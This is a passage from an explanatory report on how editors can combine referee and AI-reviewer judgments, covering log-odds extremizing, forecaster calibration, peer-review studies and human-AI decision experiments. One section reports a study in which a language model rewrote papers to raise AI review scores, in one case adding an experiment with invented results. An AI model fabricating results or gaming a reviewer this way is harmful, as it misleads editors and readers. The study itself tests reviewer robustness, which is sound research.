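| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
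| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

In the top row, each assessor's evidence favours replication by 7 to 3. Two independent pieces of that strength give odds of 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. The editor's cutoff determines whether the difference between 0.70 and 0.84 matters. With an even base rate, extremizing can't move a probability across 0.5, so an editor who uses that cutoff would reach the same verdict with or without extremizing. With the stricter cutoff of 0.75 from the earlier example, the editor would conclude "will not replicate" from the average but "will replicate" after extremizing with d = √3.

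The same two assessments are much stronger evidence when only 20% of comparable papers replicate. The odds start at 1 to 4, so an assessor who ends up at 7 to 3 must have found evidence that multiplies them by 9.3. Two such findings, if independent, raise the odds to about 22 to 1, a probability of 0.96. This assumes that both assessors took the 20% base rate into account. If the AI reviewer judged the paper as if half of all papers replicate, its 0.70 reflects weaker evidence, and 0.96 is too high.

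The bottom row shows a real conflict, which extremizing does little to resolve. The two assessments mostly cancel out, so the combined probability of 0.57 rises only to 0.61 with d = √3, and to 0.63 if the evidence is fully independent. Extremizing strengthens a conclusion on which the assessors largely agree, but when they disagree, the choice of weights matters more. If the AI's log odds get twice the weight of the human's, the combined probability falls to 0.47.

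### Where √3 comes from

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a multiplier that works reasonably well when nobody knows how the assessors' evidence overlaps. They assume, roughly, that a piece of evidence is worth less the more of the other evidence is known. This excludes cases such as two people who each see one coin toss and must give the probability that the tosses match. Together they know the answer, but each will say 0.5, and no rule can recover the answer from those two numbers.

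In a simple version of Neyman and Roughgarden's problem, two assessors have either the same evidence or separate halves of it. The best multiplier for their average's distance from the base rate is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. A multiplier of 4/3 achieves 89% of the possible improvement in either case, and no other value does as well in both. Over the wider range of situations that Neyman and Roughgarden consider, the value for two assessors is 2(√7 − 2), or about 1.29. It guarantees 76% of the improvement over the base rate that someone with all the evidence could make, compared with 71% for the plain average. They prove that no rule can guarantee more for two assessors.

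The multiplier grows with the number of assessors, to 1.42 for three and 1.62 for ten, and approaches √3 as the group gets very large. For one human and one AI, √3 is therefore larger than the theory recommends. The theory also applies to distances on the ordinary probability scale, where the result can fall below 0 or above 1. For example, multiplying the distance of 0.95 from 0.5 by 1.29 gives a probability of 1.08. Using √3 on log odds avoids this, but the proof doesn't cover it, so that rule has to be justified by its results on real forecasts.

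An editor who can estimate the overlap doesn't need a worst-case rule. Suppose the assessors' log odds are calibrated and equally informative, follow bell curves, and correlate at ρ once the outcome is known. With an even base rate, the right value is

d = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

This is the same expression as the effective number of votes in the section on shared errors. For two assessors, √3 is right when ρ is about 0.15, and 1.29 is right when ρ is about 0.55. In the image-recognition study by Steyvers and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a program, which implies a value of 1.43, and about 0.7 for two programs, which implies 1.18. If other tasks are similar, the combined probability should be about 0.77 when a human and an AI both say 0.70, and about 0.73 when two AIs do.

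### Noise, bias and information in real forecasts

Whether extremizing helps depends on why the forecasts differ. Satopää and colleagues measured this with four years of geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a US-funded forecasting tournament. Among untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, averaging the probabilities reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by about 0.07. But it also pulled forecasts towards 0.5 and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Averaging on the probit scale, which stretches the ends of the probability range much as log odds do, removed nearly all of the pull towards 0.5.

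They also tested a Bayesian method that estimates how much of the disagreement could be noise, treats the rest as separate information, and extremizes accordingly. It was the most accurate of the five statistical methods that need no track record, and only about half of its gain came from reducing noise. Its advantage depended on having many independent forecasters, and with five it was about as accurate as the probit average. It was less accurate than the probit average when nearly all the forecasters had worked in the same team, because they had already shared what they knew and their remaining disagreement was mostly noise. An editor with two or three assessors can therefore get much of the benefit by averaging log odds, and has little reason to extremize if the assessors have read one another's reports.

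### Do language models hedge?

Alur and colleagues report that language models hedge, giving probabilities too close to 0.5. In one example, OpenAI's o3 forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. Because the record had lasted 14 years, o3 estimated a chance above 99% that it would survive any given week, but then lowered its forecast for the month from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The example isn't conclusive, since that month included the Paris Olympics, when records are more likely to fall. Correcting for hedging made the AIA Forecaster more accurate on 498 ForecastBench questions, which is better evidence. Without a correction, the average of its ten agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140.

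| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted to the other questions in the set | Fitted to an older set of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the average probability | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Mean log odds times d | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Isotonic regression fits any curve that never reverses the order of two forecasts, and linear regression fits a straight line to the probabilities themselves. Every correction helped, but isotonic regression helped less than the multiplier. Fitting the multiplier to the other questions in the set was barely better than using √3, and fitting it to a different set was worse. An editor with few checked cases is therefore probably better off with a fixed multiplier than a fitted one.

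The improvement from 0.1140 to 0.1076 is about 6%. Most of it came from forecasts of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8. Extremizing hardly moves forecasts near 0.5, and those near 0 or 1 have little room to improve. Moving a correct forecast from 0.995 to 0.999 improves its Brier score by only 0.00002.

Alur and colleagues also found that the best multiplier in hindsight was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for the median superforecaster. The AI's higher figure is more likely to reflect hedging than pooled information. All ten agents use the same model, and if their log odds correlated at 0.7, the formula above would give a multiplier of only about 1.4.

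These results come from models released by 2025, and other researchers describe the opposite problem. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that language models' stated probabilities are often overconfident, citing work from 2024 and 2025. They tested their own correction on questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, but with models whose training data ended before that period. In their August 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues also note that language-model forecasters are often badly calibrated. So it remains unclear whether models released in 2026 hedge.

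Both descriptions may be correct. Single forecasts can be overconfident while the average of ten is too cautious, because averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle. Models may also hedge on some kinds of question and not on others.

An editor can check a particular AI reviewer by fitting the slope b in the Platt formula to its past assessments. A slope above 1 indicates hedging, and one below 1 indicates overconfidence. The check needs a fair number of cases. If the AI's probabilities are all near 0.30 or 0.70, the slope estimated from 100 papers has a standard error of about 0.26, so a perfectly calibrated AI could easily show a slope anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

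### When extremizing does harm

The most common danger in extremizing is shared evidence. If a referee and an AI reviewer both give 0.70 because of the same table, the right answer is 0.70, and raising it to 0.81 with a multiplier of √3 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.013. If their evidence is independent, the right answer is 0.84, and the expected score is worse by 0.021 at 0.70 but by only 0.001 at 0.81. If these are the only two possibilities, using √3 is better than leaving the figure at 0.70 when the chance of independence is above about 39%. When both assessors worked from the same manuscript, their evidence usually overlaps in part, which favours a smaller multiplier.

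Overconfident assessors need the opposite correction. If an AI reviewer assigns a probability of 0.90 to papers that replicate 75% of the time, the right multiplier is 0.5, which changes odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. A multiplier of √3 would raise the 0.90 to 0.98. Baron and colleagues later found groups of forecasters whose best multiplier was below 1, presumably because their judgments were already much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this correction anti-extremizing.

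Extremizing also makes a combined forecast worse when it is on the wrong side of 0.5, as *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns. If the evidence supports 0.40 but the assessors' average is 0.60, a multiplier of √3 raises it to 0.67. Some such errors are unavoidable, but extremizing can still help on average if they are rare enough. They are more of a problem when they have a common cause, such as an abstract that misleads every assessor or a base rate that nobody considered. The editor can correct for a known base rate with the second formula above, but can't correct a shared misreading by changing the multiplier.

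### Correcting before or after combining

The editor can recalibrate each assessor's probabilities before combining them, or recalibrate only the combined probability. Both methods give the same result if the editor averages log odds and every assessor needs the same multiplier, d, because multiplying each assessor's log odds by d before averaging is equivalent to multiplying the average by d.

The order of extremizing and averaging does matter if the editor averages ordinary probabilities. Baron and colleagues found that extremizing each forecast and then averaging did worse than extremizing the average. One likely reason is that extremizing first also exaggerates individual forecasts on the wrong side of 0.5.

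Recalibrating each assessment before combining them matters most when the human and the AI err in opposite directions. Suppose a referee is overconfident and needs their log odds multiplied by 0.5, while an AI reviewer is underconfident and needs its log odds multiplied by √3. The referee gives a paper a 0.90 chance of replicating and the AI gives it 0.30. Their mean log odds correspond to 0.66, and extremizing that by √3 gives 0.76. Recalibrating first changes the referee's 0.90 to 0.75 and the AI's 0.30 to 0.19, which brings the combined probability to 0.45. The verdict changes from "will replicate" to "will not". No positive multiplier applied after averaging could have produced this change, because the referee's overconfidence would already have outweighed the AI's underconfidence in the mean.

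Recalibrating each source first is therefore the better rule when the editor has enough past cases. The multiplier applied to the combined figure should then allow only for private information. Using √3 to correct the AI's hedging and √3 again on the combined figure would have the same effect as multiplying the AI's log odds by 3 before averaging, which is justified only if the human and the AI share almost no evidence. A single logistic regression of the outcome on both sets of log odds can make all these adjustments at once. Its two coefficients reflect each assessor's calibration, accuracy and overlap with the other, so the result needs no further extremizing.

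Editors usually have much better data on the AI than on any one referee. A workable compromise is to recalibrate the AI separately, apply one correction to all referees based on their joint record, and multiply the mean log odds of one referee and the AI by about 1.3 to 1.4. If there are too few cases even for that, editors can skip the recalibration and use the same multiplier, or none if the referee has seen the AI's review.

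## Editorial decisions, where no answer key exists

Another research team can eventually settle whether a result replicates, but more often an editor has to decide whether a paper is good enough to publish, and no later event reveals the right answer. Without an answer key, the editor can't weight assessors by their track records, measure the errors they share, or work out how far to extremize.

Under strict conditions, agreement can stand in for an answer key. Suppose two referees and an AI reviewer give yes-or-no verdicts on many papers, half of which deserve publication. If their errors are independent, the agreement formula from the section on shared errors applies. With P for the share of papers on which two assessors with accuracies a and b agree, it can be rewritten as

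2P − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three assessors give three such equations, which is enough to solve for their three accuracies. In the running example, the two referees agree with each other on 62.5% of papers, and each agrees with the AI reviewer on 67.5%. For the AI reviewer, (2a − 1)² is therefore 0.35 × 0.35/0.25 = 0.49, so its accuracy is 85%. The method doesn't require anyone to check the papers, but it treats all agreement as a sign of accuracy. If two of the assessors agree because they like the same kind of paper, the method overestimates their accuracy and underestimates the third's.

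### Acceptance, citations and replication

An editor who wants a track record for each assessor has to choose a substitute for quality. The quickest is the acceptance decision, which exists for every submission within months. An assessor scores well on it by predicting what referees and area chairs will decide, even when they are wrong. The decisions are also unstable. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers.

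Citations take years to accumulate. Papers that other researchers use get more of them, but so do papers on fashionable topics, in large fields or by famous authors. Sound negative results get fewer than they deserve, and a critical citation counts the same as an approving one.

Replication tests only whether a finding is reliable, so a trivial result can do very well. It is also expensive and doesn't apply to theoretical papers or literature surveys.

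Which assessor looks best can depend on what the assessments are compared with. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested five ways of getting an AI to score papers, mostly on 232 submissions to ICLR 2025. The methods ranked in a different order depending on whether their scores were compared with referees' scores, citations or ICLR's decisions.

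Economics journals provide a baseline for how well humans do. Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, matched submissions at four leading journals to their later citations. The referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed them closely. But papers by highly published authors received more citations than the referees' opinions implied. Editors also gave more weight to highly published referees, whose recommendations predicted citations no better than other referees' did. So even experienced editors can give some referees more weight than their track records would justify.

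Citations also depend partly on the editor's decision, because publication in a leading journal brings readers. A referee's favourable report may therefore predict citations partly by getting the paper published. An AI score that nobody saw lacks this advantage. Card and DellaVigna extended their model to allow for the effect of publication on citations.

A simpler remedy is to compare only papers that received the same decision, but that biases the comparison against the humans. Suppose human and AI scores each correlate at 0.5 with a paper's eventual citations and are otherwise unrelated. The journal accepts the 30% of papers with the highest human scores. If scores and citations follow bell curves, the human scores' correlation with citations falls to about 0.28 among accepted papers, because those papers all have similar human scores. The AI's correlation falls only to about 0.46, so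 the AI would look much better than the humans despite being equally good.

The most favourable results for AI come from *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an AI reviewer that aims to predict citations instead of referees' opinions. The researchers tested it on 2,365 AI papers that a conference had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for human ratings. But all the papers had been rejected, which narrows the range of human ratings, and the researchers picked the 1,000 using the same citations that the scores were meant to predict. They describe citations as a noisy proxy and offer the score as an optional flag for editors.

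Estimates of how well human scores predict citations vary widely. Huang and Zhou found a correlation of 0.568 in a sample chosen to cover the whole range of review scores. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports 0.14 for human scores and 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's correlation is 50% higher, but its scores explain only about 4% of the variation in citations, compared with about 2% for human scores.

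### Human and AI scores at ICLR

Baumann and colleagues collected all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The texts of these reviews were slightly more alike than those of the other reviews.

In a separate simulation, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers using the same prompt. GPT gave an average score of 7.3, Claude gave 6.1, and human reviewers gave 4.3. The table shows how closely pairs of reviewers agreed on individual papers.

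| Pair of reviewers | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|
| Two humans, all ICLR 2026 papers | 0.18 |
| Two humans, the 60 papers | 0.14 |
| Either AI and a human | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

AI scores agreed with human scores at least as well as two humans agreed with each other on the same papers, so the low correlation of 0.15 doesn't by itself show that the AI reviewed poorly. The two AI models agreed much more closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.49. They may both have recognised good papers, or they may share preferences that have little to do with quality. If they share such preferences, a second AI review adds little to the first.

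The agreement method described above can't tell these apart. For scores, the correlation between an assessor's scores and true quality replaces 2a − 1. With one human, GPT and Claude as the three assessors, the square of GPT's correlation with quality is 0.49 × 0.26/0.12, or about 1.06, which is impossible because a squared correlation can't exceed 1. Sampling error could explain this, since there were only 60 papers, but so could two assessors agreeing for reasons the third doesn't share. The same calculation gives the human a correlation of only 0.25 with quality, which an editor might wrongly take as proof that the AI reviewers were far better.

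Baumann and colleagues then used the real reviews to compare how well human and AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions. They measured this by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Only the order of the scores matters, so an offset has no effect. On the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score 0.710.

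Baumann and colleagues treat this gap as a practical drawback of AI reviews. But the area chairs had read the human reviews before deciding, so the human scores influenced the decisions they were used to predict. Suppose the editor in the running example follows a referee's verdict on 80% of papers and departs from it on the rest for unrelated reasons. The referee is right about quality 75% of the time, and an AI reviewer, which the editor never consults, is right 85% of the time. The referee's verdict matches the editor's decision on 80% of papers, but the AI's matches it on only 60.5%. Even a perfect AI reviewer would match it on only 65%.

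At ICLR the circularity was only partial, because the area chairs had also read the AI-generated reviews, which reviewers had submitted as their own official reviews. But an area chair who recognised a review as AI-written may have discounted it, and its score would then predict the decision less well, however good the review was.

Part of the gap also arises because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, which made the human averages less noisy. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores, so the gap shrank from 0.112 to 0.047. Combining all the reviews raised the AUC to 0.879 on these papers, but this doesn't prove that AI reviews improved the decisions, because the area chairs read them too.

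A fairer test compares both assessors with a judgment neither contributed to. Huang and Zhou compared one ICLR reviewer's score with the average of the paper's other reviewers and found a rank correlation of 0.445. The best AI method's correlation was less than half that across all 11,513 scored submissions. This is better evidence that human reviewers outperformed the AI, at least at predicting other reviewers' scores. But the AI was GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and it read only titles and abstracts. The human reviewers could also revise their scores after seeing one another's reviews.

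### Rewriting papers to raise AI scores

Authors may also revise their papers just to raise an AI score. To test how easy this is, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each of the 60 papers with an AI review of it and asked for a version that would score higher. They tried all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. No one ran new experiments or checked the rewritten text. The AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper.

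That gain can affect decisions because AI scores vary so little. In Fichtl and colleagues' sample, GPT-5's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0, so a gain of 0.45 would lift an average paper above about two-thirds of the others. Subtracting the same offset from every score wouldn't help, because only some authors would have rewritten their papers.

Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and more words like "robust" and "consistent", but one rewritten paper gained an experiment with invented results, and another gained a theorem without a proof. The researchers closely inspected only five papers, all with scores that had risen by at least a point, and didn't ask outside experts to compare the versions. Some of the score increase may therefore reflect clearer writing, which a human referee might also reward.

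*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. In a small check, two people judged each of the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the AI-written paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, the result exaggerates how much AI reviewers and people typically disagree.

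Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers are harder to game than AI models because each has different biases, so an author who learns to please one referee gains little with the next. A rewrite that improves one AI model's assessment of a paper can improve other models' assessments too, and if a conference uses the same model for every paper, the same kind of rewrite will work on all of them.

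### A conference that gave every paper an AI review

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they didn't replace any human reviewers. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the literature, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

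The organisers asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate the reviews, and received 5,834 responses. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising new points. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. In written comments, they complained most often that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

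Among committee respondents, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. Meanwhile, 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. This suggests that human and AI reviews catch different problems. But only 13.8% said the AI review changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it did not.

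The survey has limits. The committee had more than 28,000 members but returned only 1,434 questionnaires about AI reviews, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Everyone also knew which reviews came from AI. More importantly, every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved decisions. The low 13.8% figure could mean that the AI's points seldom mattered, or that reviewers had already made up their minds.

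Baumann and colleagues describe a NeurIPS 2026 experiment that randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which kind of AI help, if any, each reviewer had. This prevents labels from affecting the ratings, although the experiment still measures quality by human opinion.

### How editors respond to AI reviews

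At many journals, human referees submit AI-written reviews without disclosing it. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *More Versus Better*, using 10,389 reviews submitted to the management journal *Organization Science* since 2021. By early 2026, more than 30% of reviews contained some AI writing, according to the same detection software that labelled the ICLR reviews.

AI use changed what the reviews covered. The researchers compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each referee's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing emphasized theory more and data less, and they were much harder to read. As a group, the reviews that were mostly AI-written also covered a narrower range of topics. An editor who relied on them might hear less about weaknesses in the data, which often determine whether a finding is reliable.

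The amount of AI writing in a paper's reviews was not significantly related to whether the journal rejected it. The estimated chance of rejection was 3.3 percentage points higher with entirely AI-written reviews than with entirely human-written ones, with a standard error of 6.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points lower to 15 points higher, which is consistent with a substantial effect in either direction.

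Gartenberg and colleagues think editors are very likely ignoring these reviews, but the result doesn't establish this. Their measure records how much of a review AI wrote, not what the review recommended. If AI-heavy reviews were harsh about half of the papers and generous about the other half, editors could follow every one of them and the average effect would still be zero. A better test would compare how well the recommendations in AI-heavy and human reviews of the same paper predict the editor's decision.

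AI reviews may have had more influence at ICLR, possibly because conference decisions depend more on numerical scores, whereas a journal editor works mainly from the text. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an earlier analysis in which at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted. These reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers and raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

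Even within one conference, area chairs use reviews differently. Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026), in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, interviewed 27 people who had served as area chairs for ICLR. Some were hands-off, acting like judges and usually accepting the reviewers' consensus. Others joined the discussions actively and argued for papers they thought promising. An inflated AI score is more dangerous with a hands-off chair because it can pass straight into the decision. Acceptance is also a less useful measure of quality in that case, because the decision mostly repeats the reviewers' scores, and those scores will predict it well whether or not they are accurate.

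The researchers also showed the area chairs mock-ups of four AI tools. One labelled each argument in a review by topic, one rated the reviews themselves, one summarised them in the reviewers' own words, and one linked each argument to the relevant passage in the paper. The area chairs were cautiously interested but worried about biased or misleading output and about relying on it too much. The interviews were in August and September 2023, so the area chairs' opinions of AI may have changed since, but the differences in how they work probably matter as much as before.

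### Checking claims instead of adding a score

This evidence favours using an AI review as a list of claims to check rather than as another score. Without an answer key, the editor can't know how much weight an AI's score deserves. But the editor can often find out whether a table contradicts the text, whether a proof skips a case, or whether the authors tested their method on the data they used to build it. Once someone confirms such an error, it counts against the paper regardless of the AI's track record.

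The editor first sets aside the AI's score and overall verdict, then picks out the claims that would affect the decision if true and notes where in the paper each could be checked. "The contribution is incremental" can't be checked this way, although it may still prompt a question to a referee. The editor can check the remaining claims, ask a referee to do so, or send them to the authors for a reply, and then counts only the confirmed problems. If a referee and the AI both point to the same faulty table, the editor can see that it is one problem and count it once, which is impossible when each sends only a number.

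Individual claims can also have an answer key even when a whole paper doesn't. Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant errors in published papers, creating 783 altered versions, and tested whether the AAAI system's reviews mentioned the planted error. The system found 64% of the errors, while an AI given a single ordinary prompt found 43%. The system found about 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of errors in significance, which fits the respondents' complaint that it judges importance poorly. However, another AI model decided whether each review had identified the error, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

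Given these detection rates, an AI review that raises no valid problem is useful evidence about a paper's technical soundness and much weaker evidence about its importance. Suppose 20% of papers contain a serious error in correctness. If the AI would find 76% of such errors, finding none lowers the chance that a paper has one to about 6%. For errors in significance, with the same 20% starting chance but a detection rate of 45%, finding none lowers the chance only to about 12%.

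Authors' reactions also suggest that the AI's individual points are more useful than its overall judgment. In *To Trust or Not to Trust*, Leblanc and Picek (2026) collected 56 responses from authors at two computer science venues who had received an AI review that played no part in the decision. About 80% said it raised issues the human reviewers hadn't mentioned, and 82% used at least some of its suggestions, but authors generally trusted it less than the human reviews. One paper received two accepts and a weak accept from human reviewers but, on average, a weak reject from the AI. Its author complained that the AI had greatly exaggerated limitations that the paper openly acknowledged.

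Checking an AI reviewer's claims takes time, and some will be wrong. In Leblanc and Picek's survey, 52% of authors reported minor inaccuracies and 16% reported comments that were clearly incorrect, misleading or irrelevant. Baumann and colleagues cite false positive rates of up to 35% for tools that look for errors in papers. An AI reviewer can also miss deliberate deception. If a rewriting model invents the experiment the reviewer would have asked for, the reviewer may have no objection left to raise. A human who asks for the data is more likely to notice the fabrication.

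### The case for scoring

The main argument for AI scores is that editors don't have time to check every claim. At *Organization Science*, some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. A score can help them decide which papers to read first, whereas a list of ten possible problems per paper would take further work to use that way.

AI scores can also predict human decisions reasonably well. *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AiraXiv, which handled submissions for a 2025 conference on AI scientists. Three AI reviewers assessed each of 114 papers, and a human expert made the final decision. The combined AI scores correlated at 0.43 with those decisions and had an AUC of 0.78. With 42 papers accepted and 72 rejected, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC is roughly 0.69 to 0.87.

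Here the circularity may favour the AI. If the experts saw the AI reviews before deciding, the AI scores had the same advantage that human scores had at ICLR. The papers were also unusual, since 82 of the 114 were AI-generated. Their quality may have varied more than at an established conference, which would make the differences easier to detect. However, the AI reviewers gave the AI-generated papers lower average scores than the human-written ones, among both accepted and rejected papers, which counts against a simple bias towards AI writing.

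Another argument is that human scores are so noisy that even a mediocre AI score might add something. Huang and Zhou estimated the reliability of one ICLR reviewer's score at only 0.327. In their data, human scores had a correlation of 0.568 with citations, and one AI method, which scored papers in groups of five, still had a correlation of 0.304 with citations after they controlled for human scores. This implies that the best combination of the two would correlate with citations at about 0.62. This modest gain came from a small model reading abstracts, and current models reading full papers might add more. The other AI methods added nothing comparable, and an editor who values something other than citations can't assume the same gain.

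An editor who uses AI scores should not apply the cutoff meant for human scores. When Huang and Zhou's AI rated papers one at a time, it gave a failing score to only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had placed below the cutoff. It ranked the papers much better than one would expect from that figure. When the researchers moved the AI's cutoff so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human reviewers did, it agreed with the reviewers more often, but it was still less accurate than rejecting every paper would have been.

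Low AI scores are probably more useful to editors than high ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, three current models rated accepted ICLR 2026 papers higher than rejected ones. Human ratings also separated the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, but the models' ratings didn't. An editor might therefore use a low AI score as a reason to look at a paper sooner, but leave the choice among good papers to people.

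## Settling a disagreement by judgment, by formula or by a second human

When a referee and an AI reviewer reach opposite verdicts, the editor can read both and decide, apply a fixed formula, or ask another referee who has seen neither verdict to break the tie. Personal judgment is the most common choice but has the weakest record of the three.

### Leaving it to a person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Hedges' g, the measure used, is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

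That average combines two opposite results. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows the contrast well because it kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
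|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, AI advice works worst when the AI is better than the referees, which is when an editor would most like to use it. A referee who is right 75% of the time and consults an AI reviewer that is right 85% of the time is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, who were also less accurate than the AI.

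The effect of combining humans and AI also depended on the type of task. The average effect was negative when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as an editor does when predicting whether a result will replicate. When people created something, such as a text or an image, it was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

These experiments mostly tested AI systems built for a single task, and the losses may already have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. But newer evidence is no more encouraging. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and code experiments with generative AI, and the agents had included 420 papers by late October 2026. People with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also allowed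 a comparison with the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Without eight outlying experiments, the loss was smaller (g = −0.20).

Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers treat this as something to investigate further, not an established effect. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so few of the results can come from the models of late 2026.

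The pattern has exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 71% correctly, yet people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. A weaker human can therefore improve on a stronger AI's performance, although the averages show that this is uncommon.

### Whether people find out that they were wrong

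In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, first posted in December 2025, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and offered a more hopeful interpretation. They recorded whether participants had any chance to learn, and most had very little. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which they did.

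| Conditions | Results | Hedges' g against the better partner (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback on outcomes | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback on outcomes | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The last two rows cover only the conditions in which the AI explained its answers. Explanations may make wrong advice more convincing to people who never learn the outcome, but help people who do learn it to recognise the AI's typical mistakes. The evidence for this is thin, because only 24 results combine explanations with feedback. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may also have differed from those without it in other ways.

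If learning when to trust an AI depends on feedback, editors have little chance to learn it, because replications take years and most papers never get one. A forecaster whose questions resolve every month has a much better chance. Editors could get some of the same practice by judging older papers whose replication results are known, first alone and then with the AI's assessment, and checking the result after each paper.

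### How radiologists weighed an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) examined what people do wrong with advice, which the averages don't show. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability for each condition, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The researchers judged every reading against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

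The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistically ideal combination of the AI's and radiologists' assessments would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's probabilities didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it moved their probabilities towards the AI's. It helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history did improve their readings.

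Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources. On the log-odds scale, the model that fitted best was roughly

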